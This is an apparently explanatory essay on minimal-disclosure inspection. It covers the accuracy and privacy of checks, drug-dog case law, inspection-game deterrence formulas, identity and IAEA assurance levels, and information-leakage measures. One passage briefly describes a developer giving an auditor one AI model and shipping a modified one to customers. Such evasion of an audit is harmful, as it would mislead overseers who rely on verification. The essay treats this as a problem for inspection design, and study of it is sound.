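# Minimal-disclosure inspection: choosing the least revealing check that gives enough assurance

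## What an inspection has to establish, and what it exposes

Minimal-disclosure inspection means checking that someone has told the truth, or kept to a rule, while learning as little as possible about everything else. The inspector decides how sure they need to be, compares the checks that would give that much assurance, and chooses the one that reveals the least (a later section gives the rule for choosing). Arms controllers, auditors, privacy lawyers and cryptographers have all worked on this problem, mostly under their own names.

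A doorman who asks for a driving licence only needs to know whether the customer is old enough to come in, but he also sees a name, a home address, an exact date of birth and a photograph. When a bomb-sniffing dog checks a closed bag, its handler learns whether the bag smells of explosives and nothing about the clothes, letters or medicines inside. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the licence as an example of a check that reveals too much, and the dog as an example to follow.

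In *United States v. Place* (1983), federal agents had a narcotics dog sniff an air passenger's two suitcases. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that a sniff "discloses only the presence or absence of narcotics" while the bag stays shut, and said it knew of no other investigative procedure so limited. It therefore held that a sniff is not a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures. The passenger still won because the agents had kept his luggage for 90 minutes before the sniff, which shows that a check can reveal almost nothing beyond what it is meant to detect and still burden the person too much in other ways.

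### The terms, and three properties of a check

The *claim* is the exact statement that the inspection has to confirm or refute. For the doorman it is "this person is at least eighteen", which does not include the customer's address. *Assurance* is how justified the inspector is in relying on the result. *Disclosure* is everything that the inspector, or anyone who later obtains the inspector's records, learns from the check, including what the claim did not require. Disclosure reduces *privacy*, the protection of facts about persons, and *confidentiality*, the protection of trade or state secrets.

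Computer scientists who study how one party can prove a statement to another have supplied names for what a good check does. A check is *complete* if it accepts everyone who complies, and *sound* if it rejects everyone who violates the rule. Real checks manage neither perfectly, so both properties come in degrees. If a check wrongly flags 3 compliant parties in every 100, its false-alarm rate is 3% and its completeness 97%. If it catches 90 violators in every 100, its soundness is 90%, which is the same thing as its detection probability for that violation. The third property is *privacy* in a wider sense than the one above: the inspector learns whether the inspected party passed or failed, and nothing more, whether the hidden facts are personal, commercial or military. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique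 using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, set the same three requirements for inspecting nuclear warheads, a case with its own section below, and call the third "information security". (Usage varies. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), "completeness" means that a declaration leaves nothing out.)

A check can easily meet two of the three requirements. If a guard waves everybody through, the check is complete and private but catches no one. A guard who empties every bag onto a table will catch most smugglers and clear most honest travellers, but he will also see everything they packed.

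Accuracy and privacy are separate properties, but they affect each other in practice, as a dispute over drug dogs shows. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority allowed a dog sniff of a car during an ordinary traffic stop, reasoning that a sniff reveals only contraband, which nobody has a right to possess. Justice Souter dissented, writing that the infallible dog "is a creature of legal fiction" and citing a study in which dogs in artificial tests gave false positives 12.5% to 60% of the time, depending on the length of the search. A commentary on FindLaw called this objection logically irrelevant. If a quarter of a dog's alerts are wrong, it argued, the officer learns from an alert that drugs are 75% likely to be there, which is less certain information but no different in kind.

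That is right about the sniff alone, but police generally open the trunk after an alert, as they did in *Caballes*. A driver whose car sets off a false alert then has his belongings exposed too. So wherever a failed check leads to a more revealing one, a lapse in completeness makes people who complied lose privacy.

### Why ordinary checks reveal too much

Trask and colleagues say a system has *structured transparency* to the extent that it enforces standards, set in advance, for who should be able to know what and when, and what they may do with the knowledge. The aim is old, and their example is the secret ballot, which lets officials count the votes without anyone learning who voted for whom. They name three obstacles that have kept most everyday arrangements well short of structured transparency.

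The *copy problem* is that whoever receives information can keep it, pass it on or lose it. The law may punish misuse afterwards, but it cannot retrieve the copy. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), an intruder got into 5CA, an outside firm that the chat platform used for customer support, and photographs of about 70,000 users' government identity documents may have been exposed. The vendor had been using the photographs to review appeals about age, so pictures of whole documents may have leaked when only one fact about each person was at issue.

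The *bundling problem* is that the fact an inspector needs comes tied to others. This happens for two reasons, which call for different remedies. One is packaging, since the licensing office prints everything on a single card. The other is that a fact may not be believable by itself. Trask and colleagues observe that a customer who cut the birth date out of a licence and showed only that scrap would not get in. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is because the doorman has to compare the card with the person holding it. *Structured Transparency Continued*, a lesson from OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, raises the question of how anyone could verify a card that showed only YES. The details the doorman has no need to know also protect him from fakes, because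 a forger finds it hard to make many details agree with each other and with the bearer's face.

A trusted third party can look at everything and report only the answer, but that adds another person who knows everything and might misuse it. This is the *recursive oversight problem*, because somebody must then watch the third party. A tax auditor has to go through a company's cash flows in detail to find out whether there was fraud, and a financial regulator checking whether lenders treated applicants fairly needs both the applicants' credit scores and the data behind them. In the Discord case, the documents leaked from the firm that reviewed them.

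Bluemke and colleagues later added an *edit problem*, in which whoever holds the information may alter it before sending it and the recipient cannot tell. For example, a developer might submit one AI model to an auditor and deliver a modified one to customers. An edit deceives the inspector, whereas copying, bundling and recursive oversight mostly harm the inspected party.

Trask and colleagues accept that nobody will ever truly solve the copy problem, but they think digital tools can deal with much of the bundling and oversight problems. They sort the tools by five components of a controlled flow of information, which they illustrate with the example of sending a letter.

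| Component | What it guarantees | In the case of a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Those who process the information cannot read it | The envelope |
| Output privacy | The recipient cannot work back from the result to what lay behind it | Leaving sensitive matters out of the letter |
| Input verification | The information comes from a source the recipient trusts | The signature |
| Output verification | The processing was the processing agreed on | A wax seal, which shows that nobody has tampered with the letter |
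| Flow governance | Nobody can change these arrangements against the wishes of those with a stake in them | A safe whose combination only the recipient knows |

Not every flow needs all five components. Trask and colleagues suggest that a scheme for saving energy with household meter readings could probably do without the two verification components, because no party gains by falsifying the data. Inspections usually do need verification, because they exist to check parties that may have a reason to cheat. When records were kept on paper, inspectors dealt with cheating by looking at more of them, so stronger verification meant less privacy.

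### Whether the inspector needs the data

This trade is avoidable if the inspector can get a trustworthy answer about whether the claim is true without learning anything else about the inspected party. The inspector acts on whether the claim is true, so other facts matter to the decision only as evidence for or against the claim. If the answer can be trusted without them, they add nothing to the decision and only increase what can leak. Trask and colleagues apply this reasoning to audits, where an outside auditor could run targeted tests on hidden records, looking for patterns typical of fraud, and learn only the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* relies on the same reasoning when it proposes that a party to an agreement demonstrate compliance without revealing its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system.

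Nearly all the difficulty is in making the result trustworthy. The other details on a driving licence seem irrelevant to an age check, but they are the reason to believe the birth date. An inspector who gives up such extra data needs other grounds for trusting the question, the inputs and the way the check is carried out.

A well-run check on genuine material is still useless if it tests for the wrong thing. A narcotics dog, for example, will pass a suitcase with a bomb in it. Other mismatches are harder to foresee. In an experiment described in the review *Canine Olfaction*, Lazarowski and Dorman tested dogs that had learned to detect potassium chlorate, an ingredient of some home-made explosives. When they presented four explosive mixtures containing the chemical, 87% of the dogs missed at least one. The dogs had learned the smell of the pure substance, but the people relying on them wanted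 to know about bombs. A person searching a bag might have noticed a suspicious powder. A narrower check depends more on how the claim is worded. The parties often negotiate that wording, and the inspected party has every reason to prefer a question it can pass. Trask and colleagues raise a related worry when they ask for whom an "ideal" flow of information is ideal.

The inputs must also be authentic. A borrowed licence is a real document with accurate details, but they describe someone else. Vavrek and colleagues concede that comparing a warhead with a reference object is worthless unless the reference is a real warhead, and they leave open how inspectors would establish that. OpenMined imagines a researcher who may compute on medical records but not see them, and 635 data owners who all say they hold breast cancer records. Perhaps 40 are well-known hospitals, which can sign for their data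 and have a reputation to lose. With the other 595, the first user can only check the data by trying it. A digital signature shows who vouched for a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the contents were true to begin with.

Assurance also depends on who ran the check and how. *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* lists errors that a sniffer dog's handler can make: the handler may overlook an alert, call one that the dog did not give, or cue the dog unintentionally. An outsider who sees only "alert" or "no alert" from a drug dog cannot tell these errors from a correct result. The problem is worse when the inspected party runs the check itself. Bluemke and colleagues note that if a company evaluates its own model and passes on the score, the outside researcher needs proof that the company ran the agreed code without changing it.

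None of these needs forces the inspector to see everything. A licensing office could sign a bare statement that its bearer is over eighteen, and a tester could measure how often a dog and its handler are right by hiding samples from both. But the doorman then relies on the office, and the police rely on the tester. An inspector can therefore do without the full data if there are independent grounds for trusting the question, the inputs and the conduct of the check. Without those grounds, a private "yes" gives about as much assurance as OpenMined's card.

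### Transparency and trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argued in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, that letting anyone inspect everything, which many people would consider the safe course, would not even produce the trust it promises. She distinguished secrecy from deception. Transparency destroys secrecy, but deception is what damages trust, and the two are only loosely connected. People confide in a doctor because the doctor keeps secrets, and nobody thinks the doctor dishonest for it. Openness may even encourage dishonesty, as when an employer who knows that a reference will become public writes a bland one. Large amounts of unsorted material are also useless to the public unless somebody sorts and assesses them, and the public then has to trust the sorters.

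O'Neill also observes that trust seems to have declined during the same years that openness advanced. This is the weakest part of her case by her own standards, because she argues elsewhere in the lectures that polls record only what people say about trust, and that there is no very good evidence that people trust less than they did. The mechanisms she describes do not depend on a decline in trust.

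She instead recommends something close to a limited check. People place trust well, she argues, when they can trace a specific claim to a specific source and test it, and more information is no substitute for that. But her lectures also give reasons not to reduce inspection to a few simple readings. She criticises performance indicators that officials choose because they are easy to measure. Schools pick the examination board with the easier papers, and hospitals shorten their waiting lists by concentrating on the procedures that shorten them fastest. A pass-or-fail check that the inspected party knows in advance invites the same behaviour. This is the problem of the wrong question again, although the question may have been a fair one until people began to work towards it. She prefers independent judges with enough time and experience to assess what an institution has done.

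Openness lets outsiders find things that nobody thought to ask about, which no prearranged check can do. A drug dog's alert, for example, concerns only one car, and no number of alerts will reveal how often the dogs are wrong. Reason's *Four-Legged Warrants* recounts how the Chicago Tribune went through records of traffic stops in the Chicago suburbs from 2007 to 2009 and found that police had turned up drugs or drug paraphernalia in only 44% of the vehicles to which dogs had alerted. Some of the other alerts may have been to traces of drugs no longer in the car, and the share of alerts that prove right depends on how many drivers carry drugs as well as on the dogs. Suppose that 20 cars in 1,000 contain drugs, and that a dog finds all 20 and wrongly alerts at 25 of the other 980. Only 44% of its alerts will be right, even though it correctly passed more than 97% of the cars without drugs.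 Still, drivers, judges and police all had reason to want to know the Tribune's figure, and the newspaper could work it out because the records were available to examine.

But the reporters needed a record of how the alerts had turned out, and they could count the outcomes without an inventory of anybody's trunk. Being open about the checks while protecting the privacy of the people checked provides much of the benefit of openness. The rest is harder to get. Bluemke and colleagues grant that publishing an AI model outright lets any researcher probe it for biases and dangers, but the developer can then neither see how others use it nor take it back, which is the copy problem in its most severe form. They are more favorable to access through an interface, where outsiders can ask many questions of their own without receiving the model, and the developer can cut off access if something goes wrong.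 An interface will not help with a fault that shows only in the parts nobody may open. Full access has an advantage there, because a limited inspection can only settle claims that someone has already thought to make.

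## Setting the assurance an action requires

How sure an inspector needs to be depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A cinema can accept an age check that occasionally admits a fifteen-year-old to a film for over-sixteens, but a check that unreliable would be useless for guarding plutonium. It helps to set the standard before comparing checks, because too low a standard lets violations through and too high a standard makes the inspected party give up information for no benefit.

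If the standard can be expressed as a number, that number is the detection probability, p. It is the chance that the inspector checks a party multiplied by the chance that the check exposes a violation. If an inspector checks one party in five at random and the check catches 90% of violators, p is 0.18. To find the p that a risk requires, the inspector can work out either what would deter a violator or how much undetected harm is acceptable.

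### Deterring a violator

Suppose a would-be violator gains g if nobody notices and loses F if caught, both measured against what he would have had by complying. He escapes with probability 1 − p, so a violation brings him (1 − p)g − pF on average, while compliance brings zero. Violating stops being worthwhile once pF is at least (1 − p)g, which rearranges to

p ≥ g/(g + F).

With g = 2 and F = 10, p must be at least 2/12, or one in six. At one in six, the violator is indifferent between violating and complying, so a cautious inspector aims for a slightly higher p. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for a state under an arms-control treaty.

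Only the ratio of F to g matters. Raising F from 10 to 98 lowers the required p from one in six to one in fifty. This can be attractive when inspections are intrusive, since everyone inspected loses some privacy but the penalty is meant only for violators. In practice, F is limited to what somebody is able and willing to impose, and false alarms (discussed in a later section) would subject innocent people to the penalty too.

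The reasoning also applies only to violators who choose to violate and mind being caught. A laboratory technician who mislabels a container by mistake hasn't weighed g against F, though a penalty may make technicians more careful in general. Someone who expects to die in an attack has an F near zero, and so does someone using a stolen identity if the penalty will fall on the identity's owner. The required p is then near 1, which few checks can reach.

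The value of g can also change. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that weak verification of a treaty both lowers the risk of being caught and gives each state more reason to break the treaty preemptively, in case others are already doing so. In the terms used here, g rises as p falls, so an inspector who estimated g in calmer times will have set p too low.

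### Limiting the loss

An inspector who cannot rely on deterrence can limit the expected loss instead. Let q be the probability that a party violates the rule, L the harm that an undetected violation does, and T the largest expected loss per party that the inspector will tolerate. A violation escapes notice with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is q(1 − p)L. Keeping it at or below T requires

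p ≥ 1 − T/(qL).

If q = 1%, L = 10 million and T = 10,000, the expected loss without inspection is 100,000. That is ten times what the inspector will tolerate, so the check must catch at least 90% of violations (p ≥ 0.9). If L is only 100,000, the expected loss without inspection is 1,000, which is already within the tolerance, and the formula gives a negative number. There is then no reason to inspect, even if the check is cheap or discreet.

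The calculation assumes that catching a violation prevents the harm, which is true only if the inspector catches it in time. If a fifth of the harm occurs despite detection, even a perfect check in the first example leaves an expected loss of 20,000, twice the tolerance, and meeting the tolerance requires reducing q or L by other means. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models this time limit as a "critical time", the longest a violation may go undetected if the agreement is to meet its objectives.

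The tolerated-loss condition also assumes that q stays the same whatever the inspector does. That is roughly true of accidents, equipment faults and attackers who will try regardless, so the condition suits those cases. Deterrence suits violators with something to lose, such as fare dodgers, companies and governments. A check that has to deal with both kinds of violator must meet the higher of the two figures. An inspector who relies on deterrence against a very large harm would also do well to calculate the tolerated loss, taking q as the chance that the estimate of the violator's motives is wrong.

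### When the violator reacts to the plan

*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an *inspection game* as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping to an obligation. That party may have an interest in breaking the obligation, and plans any violation with the inspections in mind. The ideal inspection scheme leads the other party to comply. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1995) traces the subject to arms-control problems of the 1960s and stresses that inspectors have to use their limited resources strategically.

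Avenhaus's simplest example is ticket inspection on Munich's public transport. The model assumes that passengers have no moral reason to pay, so if the operator never checked tickets, nobody would buy one. If it checked every passenger, everybody would pay, and the operator would be spending money on inspectors who never caught anyone. In either case, one side would have a reason to change its behaviour. The game reaches equilibrium only when the operator checks at random, at a rate equal to the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, that is one journey in twenty. The deterrence condition gives the same rate. A dodger who is caught pays the fine but has saved the fare, so g is 3, F is 57, and 3/(3 + 57) is 1/20.

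At that rate passengers gain nothing on average by dodging, but some still do. In the model, their share is the cost of checking one passenger divided by the fine, or one in forty if a check costs €1.50. If fewer people dodged, the fines would no longer cover the checks and the operator would check less often. The checking rate therefore depends on the passengers' costs rather than the operator's, which instead determine how many passengers dodge.

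In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the city's ticket inspectors, although Avenhaus estimated that the city was checking at roughly the right rate. One reason he gives for the shortfall is that habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors before a check began. If the people most likely to cheat can see a random check coming, their chance of being checked is much lower than the average.

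The operator can do better by announcing its rate and committing to it. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, analyses an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over a period. If the inspector commits to a randomised schedule, the other party complies as long as inspections remain, whereas it would sometimes break the rules under the same schedule without the commitment. The inspector can therefore publish the odds, provided the dates stay secret. But a treaty that allows a fixed number of visits a year may stop deterring violations after the last one.

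A check that the inspected party does not notice can also deter more than an equally accurate one that it does. Avenhaus considers a facility that has a thorough inspection at the end of each year, which always finds a violation, and one lighter inspection earlier in the year. The violator gains more the longer the violation lasts. Suppose the lighter inspection never makes a mistake. If the violator can see when it has happened, he can begin the day after, and the inspector does best to hold it halfway through the year. Avenhaus's formulas then imply that the penalty must exceed half of what a full year's violation would bring to deter him. If he cannot see it, the inspector does best to pick the date at random, and a penalty above about 37% of the full-year gain is enough.

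A strategic violator also goes where p is lowest. According to Baker, the international system for verifying that states were not diverting nuclear material to weapons was at first designed around declared facilities, and it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. These weapons programmes all came to light or ended before they produced a weapon, but Iraq's came close. However high p was at declared sites, it gave little protection against a government that built elsewhere. p has to reach the required level on every practical route to the violation, including routes that inspectors do not normally watch.

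Arms-control officials have complained that these models treat a state as a potential cheat even after it has ratified the treaty. Avenhaus replies that an analyst can show that compliance is a state's best choice only by working out what the state would gain from a violation.

### How real schemes grade assurance

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) are the current rules of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology for checking who is using a government website. They grade three things separately, each from 1 to 3: the proof of who somebody is, the login, and the passing of identity information from one organisation to another. (NIST abbreviates the login grade to AAL, which has nothing to do with the AI Assurance Levels that a later section covers.)

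An agency chooses a level by estimating the harm that would follow if an intruder got in as a member of a particular group of users. NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, which sets out the procedure, gives the example of a tax website used by citizens looking up their own returns, preparers filing for clients, and administrators controlling everyone's access. An intruder could do different damage in each role, so each group gets its own rating of low, moderate or high. For proof of identity, these ratings initially lead to levels 1, 2 and 3. Level 1 is meant to stop invented identities and attacks that are easy to repeat on a large scale. Level 2 adds protection against basic forgery and theft of documents, and level 3 is aimed at advanced forgery.

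The agency must then assess the harm the identity check itself might do, including harm to privacy, and may change the level as a result. It can also require no proof of identity if the service needs no personal information or if taking people's word for who they are would do little harm. This resembles the case in which qL is already below T. But the initial rating depends mainly on L, how bad an intrusion would be. The agency examines the likely frequency of attempts, which affects q, mainly at a later stage, when it assesses current threats.

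The European Union's eIDAS Regulation of 2014, which lets people use an electronic identity from one member state for public services in another, defines three levels, low, substantial and high, by how much confidence they give in a claimed identity. Controls at the low level are meant to decrease the risk of misuse, those at the substantial level to decrease it substantially, and those at the high level to prevent it. Taken literally, "prevent" would require certainty (a p of 1), which no identity check achieves. The public body that runs a service decides which level to require.

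The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) starts from physical quantities. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition) defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, and for highly enriched uranium it is the amount that contains 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The *conversion time* is the time needed to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon, estimated at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel. Inspectors have to look more often where the conversion time is short, because they need to find out about a diversion before the material becomes a weapon.

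Unlike the two identity schemes, the IAEA also attaches probabilities to its grades. When inspectors choose which items in a store to measure, they commonly plan for a low, medium or high detection probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9. The actual probability may be lower, according to the glossary, because inspectors can measure a falsified item and fail to recognise it. For example, if one item is falsified, and it has a 90% chance of being in the sample and an 80% chance of being recognised when measured, the detection probability p is 0.72.

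| Scheme | Levels | What the level is tied to | Number or rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, identity proofing | 1, 2, 3 | Harm if an intruder gets in as a given kind of user | Rank |
| EU, electronic identity | Low, substantial, high | Confidence in the claimed identity | Rank |
| IAEA, verification level | Low, medium, high | Chance of finding a diversion of a stated amount | Number: 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 |

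A website can use ranked levels to see that level 3 is harder to defeat than level 2. But if the tolerated-loss calculation requires a p of 0.9, the label "substantial" does not show whether a scheme reaches it. The inspector needs test results to determine that, such as how often forged documents get through. NIST calls it impractical to design levels that cover every risk an organisation will face, and treats its own levels as a starting point.

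The IAEA's numbers are more useful, but they do not come from either formula. The glossary describes the agency's analysis of how a state might acquire bomb material as technical, with no judgement about whether the state intends to. In effect, the agency leaves out q, the probability that a state will cheat. It could hardly publish such estimates when it depends on the cooperation of the states it inspects. But leaving q out raises the cost of inspection. Roberts finds in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the goals for timely detection are clear but cover hundreds of very low-risk facilities, and that the agency cannot afford to meet them everywhere. *Detection probabilities in fuel cycle oriented safeguards* treats the significant quantities and time limits as established, but the detection probabilities as still open to interpretation.

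### When the inputs are guesses

Anyone who wants a particular answer from these formulas can get it by adjusting q, L or T, which are often little better than guesses. Even the IAEA's physical quantities are in dispute. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that a one-kiloton bomb would take 3 kg of weapon-grade plutonium if its maker had low technical capability, and 1 kg if its maker had high capability. A 20-kiloton bomb would take at most 6 kg. The IAEA's 8 kg includes an allowance for material lost in manufacture, so the figures are not directly comparable. But if the critics are right, an inspection designed to detect the loss of 8 kg with a probability of 0.9 would be less likely to detect the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb.

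The critics could make this argument only because the IAEA had published a number instead of requiring "high" assurance. NIST gets some of the same benefit by requiring any agency that sets thresholds for low, moderate and high harm to write them down and apply them consistently.

Rough ranges for q and L can also be enough to decide many cases. Suppose the inspector in the earlier example believes only that q lies between 0.5% and 2% and L between 5 million and 20 million, with T still at 10,000. The expected loss without inspection then lies between 25,000 and 400,000, and the required p between 0.6 and 0.975. A check that catches half of all violations is inadequate throughout these ranges, while one that catches 98% is always sufficient, so greater accuracy cannot justify a more revealing check. If L is a hundred times smaller, the expected loss never exceeds 4,000, which is below T,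 so there is no reason to inspect even on the most pessimistic assumptions.

This works only when the ranges are fairly narrow. With L at 10 million and T at 10,000, a q of 0.1% requires no inspection, while a q of 10% requires a p of 0.99. An inspector who cannot place q within a factor of ten either way, which is common with a new kind of risk, learns almost nothing from the formula. The deterrence condition may then be more useful because it does not involve q, though it helps only with violators who can be deterred. If g is between 2 and 4 and F is between 5 and 10, the required p lies between one in six and four in nine, so a check that catches half of all violators is enough.

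Unlike the other inputs, T is a decision about how much harm to accept, and more data will not settle it. The people who would suffer the harm and those who would be inspected will probably want different values, so someone with the authority to choose between them has to set T openly.

Experience can improve the estimate of q. NIST recommends that agencies track confirmed, suspected and reported fraud, and revise their controls based on the results. But the confirmed cases are only the ones that somebody caught. If a check finds 9 violators in every 1,000 people, the true number is about 10 if the check catches 90% of violators, but about 30 if it catches only 30%. An inspector therefore has to measure p separately, for instance by sending known forgeries through the check, before relying on the number of violations found to estimate q.

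## Measuring how much a check reveals

When several checks reach the detection probability that a risk requires, the inspector needs to rank them by how much they disclose. Information theory measures disclosure in bits, based on how much a result changes what the inspector can infer. Counting the pages or objects the inspector sees does not work, because a thick file may repeat what the inspector already knew, and a single line may reveal a trade secret.

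### Average and worst-case leakage

Suppose an object has one of 16 designs, all equally likely as far as the inspector knows. A yes-or-no test that is positive for eight of them halves the possibilities whatever the result, so it reveals 1 bit. Four such tests, each halving the designs that remain, would identify the design, so the whole secret is 4 bits.

Another test is positive for only one of the 16 designs. A "no" occurs 15 times in 16, leaves the other 15 designs possible, and reveals log₂(16/15), or 0.09 bits. A "yes" identifies the design and reveals log₂ 16, or 4 bits. The average is 15/16 × 0.09 + 1/16 × 4, or 0.34 bits. The single-design test therefore reveals about a third as much as the halving test on average, but four times as much in the worst case.

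The average is called the *mutual information* between the result and the secret. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that an average suits a communication line that carries many messages, but not an adversary who sees only one output or a few. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) gives an example where the average is misleading. The secret is a number with 65,536 equally likely values, or 16 bits. One program prints the whole number if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. Another always prints the last three bits. The first program leaks less on average, 2.17 bits against 3, but someone who sees the first program's output can name the secret at least one time in eight, compared with one time in 8,192 for the second.

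Smith therefore proposes measuring how much a result improves an adversary's chance of guessing the secret in one try. He also uses a password checker to show that judging a check only by its most revealing answer can be misleading. A correct guess reveals the password completely, so by that measure an ordinary login screen is no better than a program that prints the password.

| Measure | Halving test | Single-design test |
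|---|---|---|
| Average (mutual information) | 1 bit | 0.34 bits |
| Improvement in one guess | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Worst single answer | 1 bit | 4 bits |

The one-guess measure does not distinguish the two tests, because either one raises the chance of guessing the design correctly from 1 in 16 to 2 in 16. In *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022) suggest keeping the whole distribution of leakage across the possible answers. They score each answer by the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any value of the secret, then set a limit that the score may exceed only with some small probability. The single-design test leaks about 0.09 bits with probability 15/16 and 4 bits with probability 1/16. Whether a 1 in 16 chance of revealing the whole secret is acceptable depends on the secret, and Saeidian and colleagues suggest that it may not be in fields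 such as health care.

(Usage varies here too. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) uses "worst-case leakage" for the largest average that any set of starting beliefs could produce, which is never more than 1 bit for a yes-or-no test.)

The inspected party has another reason to distrust the average, because it already knows which design it owns. If the single-design test checks for that design, an accurate test will return "yes" and reveal 4 bits. The 0.34-bit average includes the results for 15 designs that the party does not own.

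Some disclosure is unavoidable, because the inspector has to learn whether the claim is true. Suppose the object has one of 16 equally likely designs. If the claim is that it has one of eight permitted designs, any check that confirms this reveals at least 1 bit. Looking at the blueprints reveals 4 bits, and a better check can avoid revealing the other 3. If the claim is that the object has one particular design, any check that confirms it reveals all 4 bits. A party worried about disclosure should therefore consider how the claim is worded before considering the inspection equipment.

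The count should also include everything the inspector can observe, not only the official answer. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) cites a case of accidental leakage in which an eavesdropper on an encrypted connection could see only when each keystroke was sent. The timing cut the number of passwords worth trying by a factor of at least 250, which is a leak of about 8 bits. A pass-or-fail device that takes longer on some objects than others could leak information in the same way.

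### Measuring learning against the truth

The figures so far assume that the inspector has no prior opinion about the 16 designs. Real inspectors have intelligence reports and hunches, some of them wrong. Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, propose a measure that accounts for such prior beliefs. They devised it to compare ways of checking warheads before dismantlement (a later section explains how the measurements work), and note that it would also suit other private information, such as medical records.

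They start from the inspector's prior belief, p₀(θ), which is the probability that the inspector gives to each possible value θ of the secret property. After a measurement gives the result x, the inspector updates the belief by Bayes' theorem:

p₁(θ) = p₀(θ) × p(x given θ) / p₀(x).

Here p(x given θ) is the chance that an object with property θ would produce x, and p₀(x) is how likely the inspector thought x was before the check. A value of θ gains probability if it makes x more likely than the inspector expected, and loses probability if it makes x less likely.

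The next step is to measure how wrong a belief is. Macdonald and Kemp use the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the true distribution of the property and the inspector's belief:

D = Σ p_true(θ) × log₂(p_true(θ) / p(θ)).

D is zero if the belief matches the truth exactly, and grows as the belief gives less probability to what is actually the case. The amount the inspector learns is D before the measurement minus D after it. For a single object with a definite design, this reduces to log₂(b/a), where a and b are the probabilities the inspector gave to the true design before and after. If that probability rises from 1/16 to 1/8, the inspector has learned 1 bit. If a freak reading lowers it to 1/32 instead, the inspector has learned −1 bit, meaning the check has misled them.

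To judge a check before anyone runs it, the owner needs the average over the results that might occur. Macdonald and Kemp show that this average splits into two parts:

learning = I(θ; x) + D(p_true(x) ‖ p₀(x)).

They call the mutual information I(θ; x) *natural learning*. An inspector with correct expectations would still gain this much from the measurement. The other term, *corrective learning*, is the divergence between how often each result actually occurs and how often the inspector expected it to.

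Suppose that 90% of a state's warheads are of type A and 10% of type B, and that a test tells the two apart without error. The inspector had expected equal numbers, and so expected the A result half the time. The corrective learning is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits.

The natural learning is 0.47 bits, which brings the total to 1 bit. This is correct because every test raises the inspector's probability for the true type from one half to one.

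The owner can calculate the 0.47 bits of natural learning from its knowledge of its own warheads and the physics of the test, without knowing anything about the inspector. The 0.53 bits of corrective learning depend on what the inspector believed beforehand, which the owner can only guess. Because corrective learning is never negative, the natural learning is a lower bound on what the inspector will learn on average. This bound holds only if the inspector understands how the measurement works. If the owner scrambles the readings with a secret key, an inspector who takes them at face value may learn less than the bound, or end up with a less accurate idea of the warhead than before.

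Macdonald and Kemp write that they could not find their measure in the literature, but Clarkson, Myers and Schneider had proposed nearly the same one for computer programs 13 years earlier, in *Belief in Information Flow* (2005). The two groups were working on very different problems, which is some evidence that the measure is a natural way to describe an observer who may be wrong.

### Why entropy alone is not enough

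The usual approach measures learning as a fall in *entropy*, the number of bits of uncertainty in somebody's belief. Macdonald and Kemp object that the average fall in entropy equals the mutual information only if the inspector's prior was already correct. In that case there would have been little to keep secret. Their more basic objection is that entropy measures how sure the inspector is, and a person can be sure and wrong. If the inspector becomes convinced of a false design, entropy falls as though the secret had leaked, although the owner would be delighted. (They add a technical complaint: for quantities that vary continuously, entropy can be negative or undefined, which makes comparisons awkward.)

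Entropy can also understate how much a check reveals. Clarkson and colleagues imagine a password that is A, B or C, and an attacker who is 98% sure that it is A because an informant said so. The password is actually C. The attacker tries A, fails, and now thinks B and C equally likely. Their uncertainty has risen from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, so by the entropy measure they have lost information. But the probability they assign to the true password has risen from 1% to 50%, a gain of 5.64 bits.

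To test the two measures, Macdonald and Kemp simulated 10,000 warheads. Each had a single secret property, which varied around 40 with a standard deviation of 7, and the inspector took up to 100 readings of each warhead with the random scatter typical of radiation counts. Averaged over all the warheads, both measures closely tracked the improvement in the inspector's estimates. For individual warheads, the new measure had a correlation of 0.88 with the error in the inspector's best estimate, compared with 0.45 for entropy. Entropy indicated that the inspector had learned something from almost every reading, including readings that moved the estimate away from the true value.

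They then added a secret random number to each reading. The inspector's estimates settled on a value that was off by 9.5 on average. The entropy measure kept rising much as before, while the new measure fell in almost every case.

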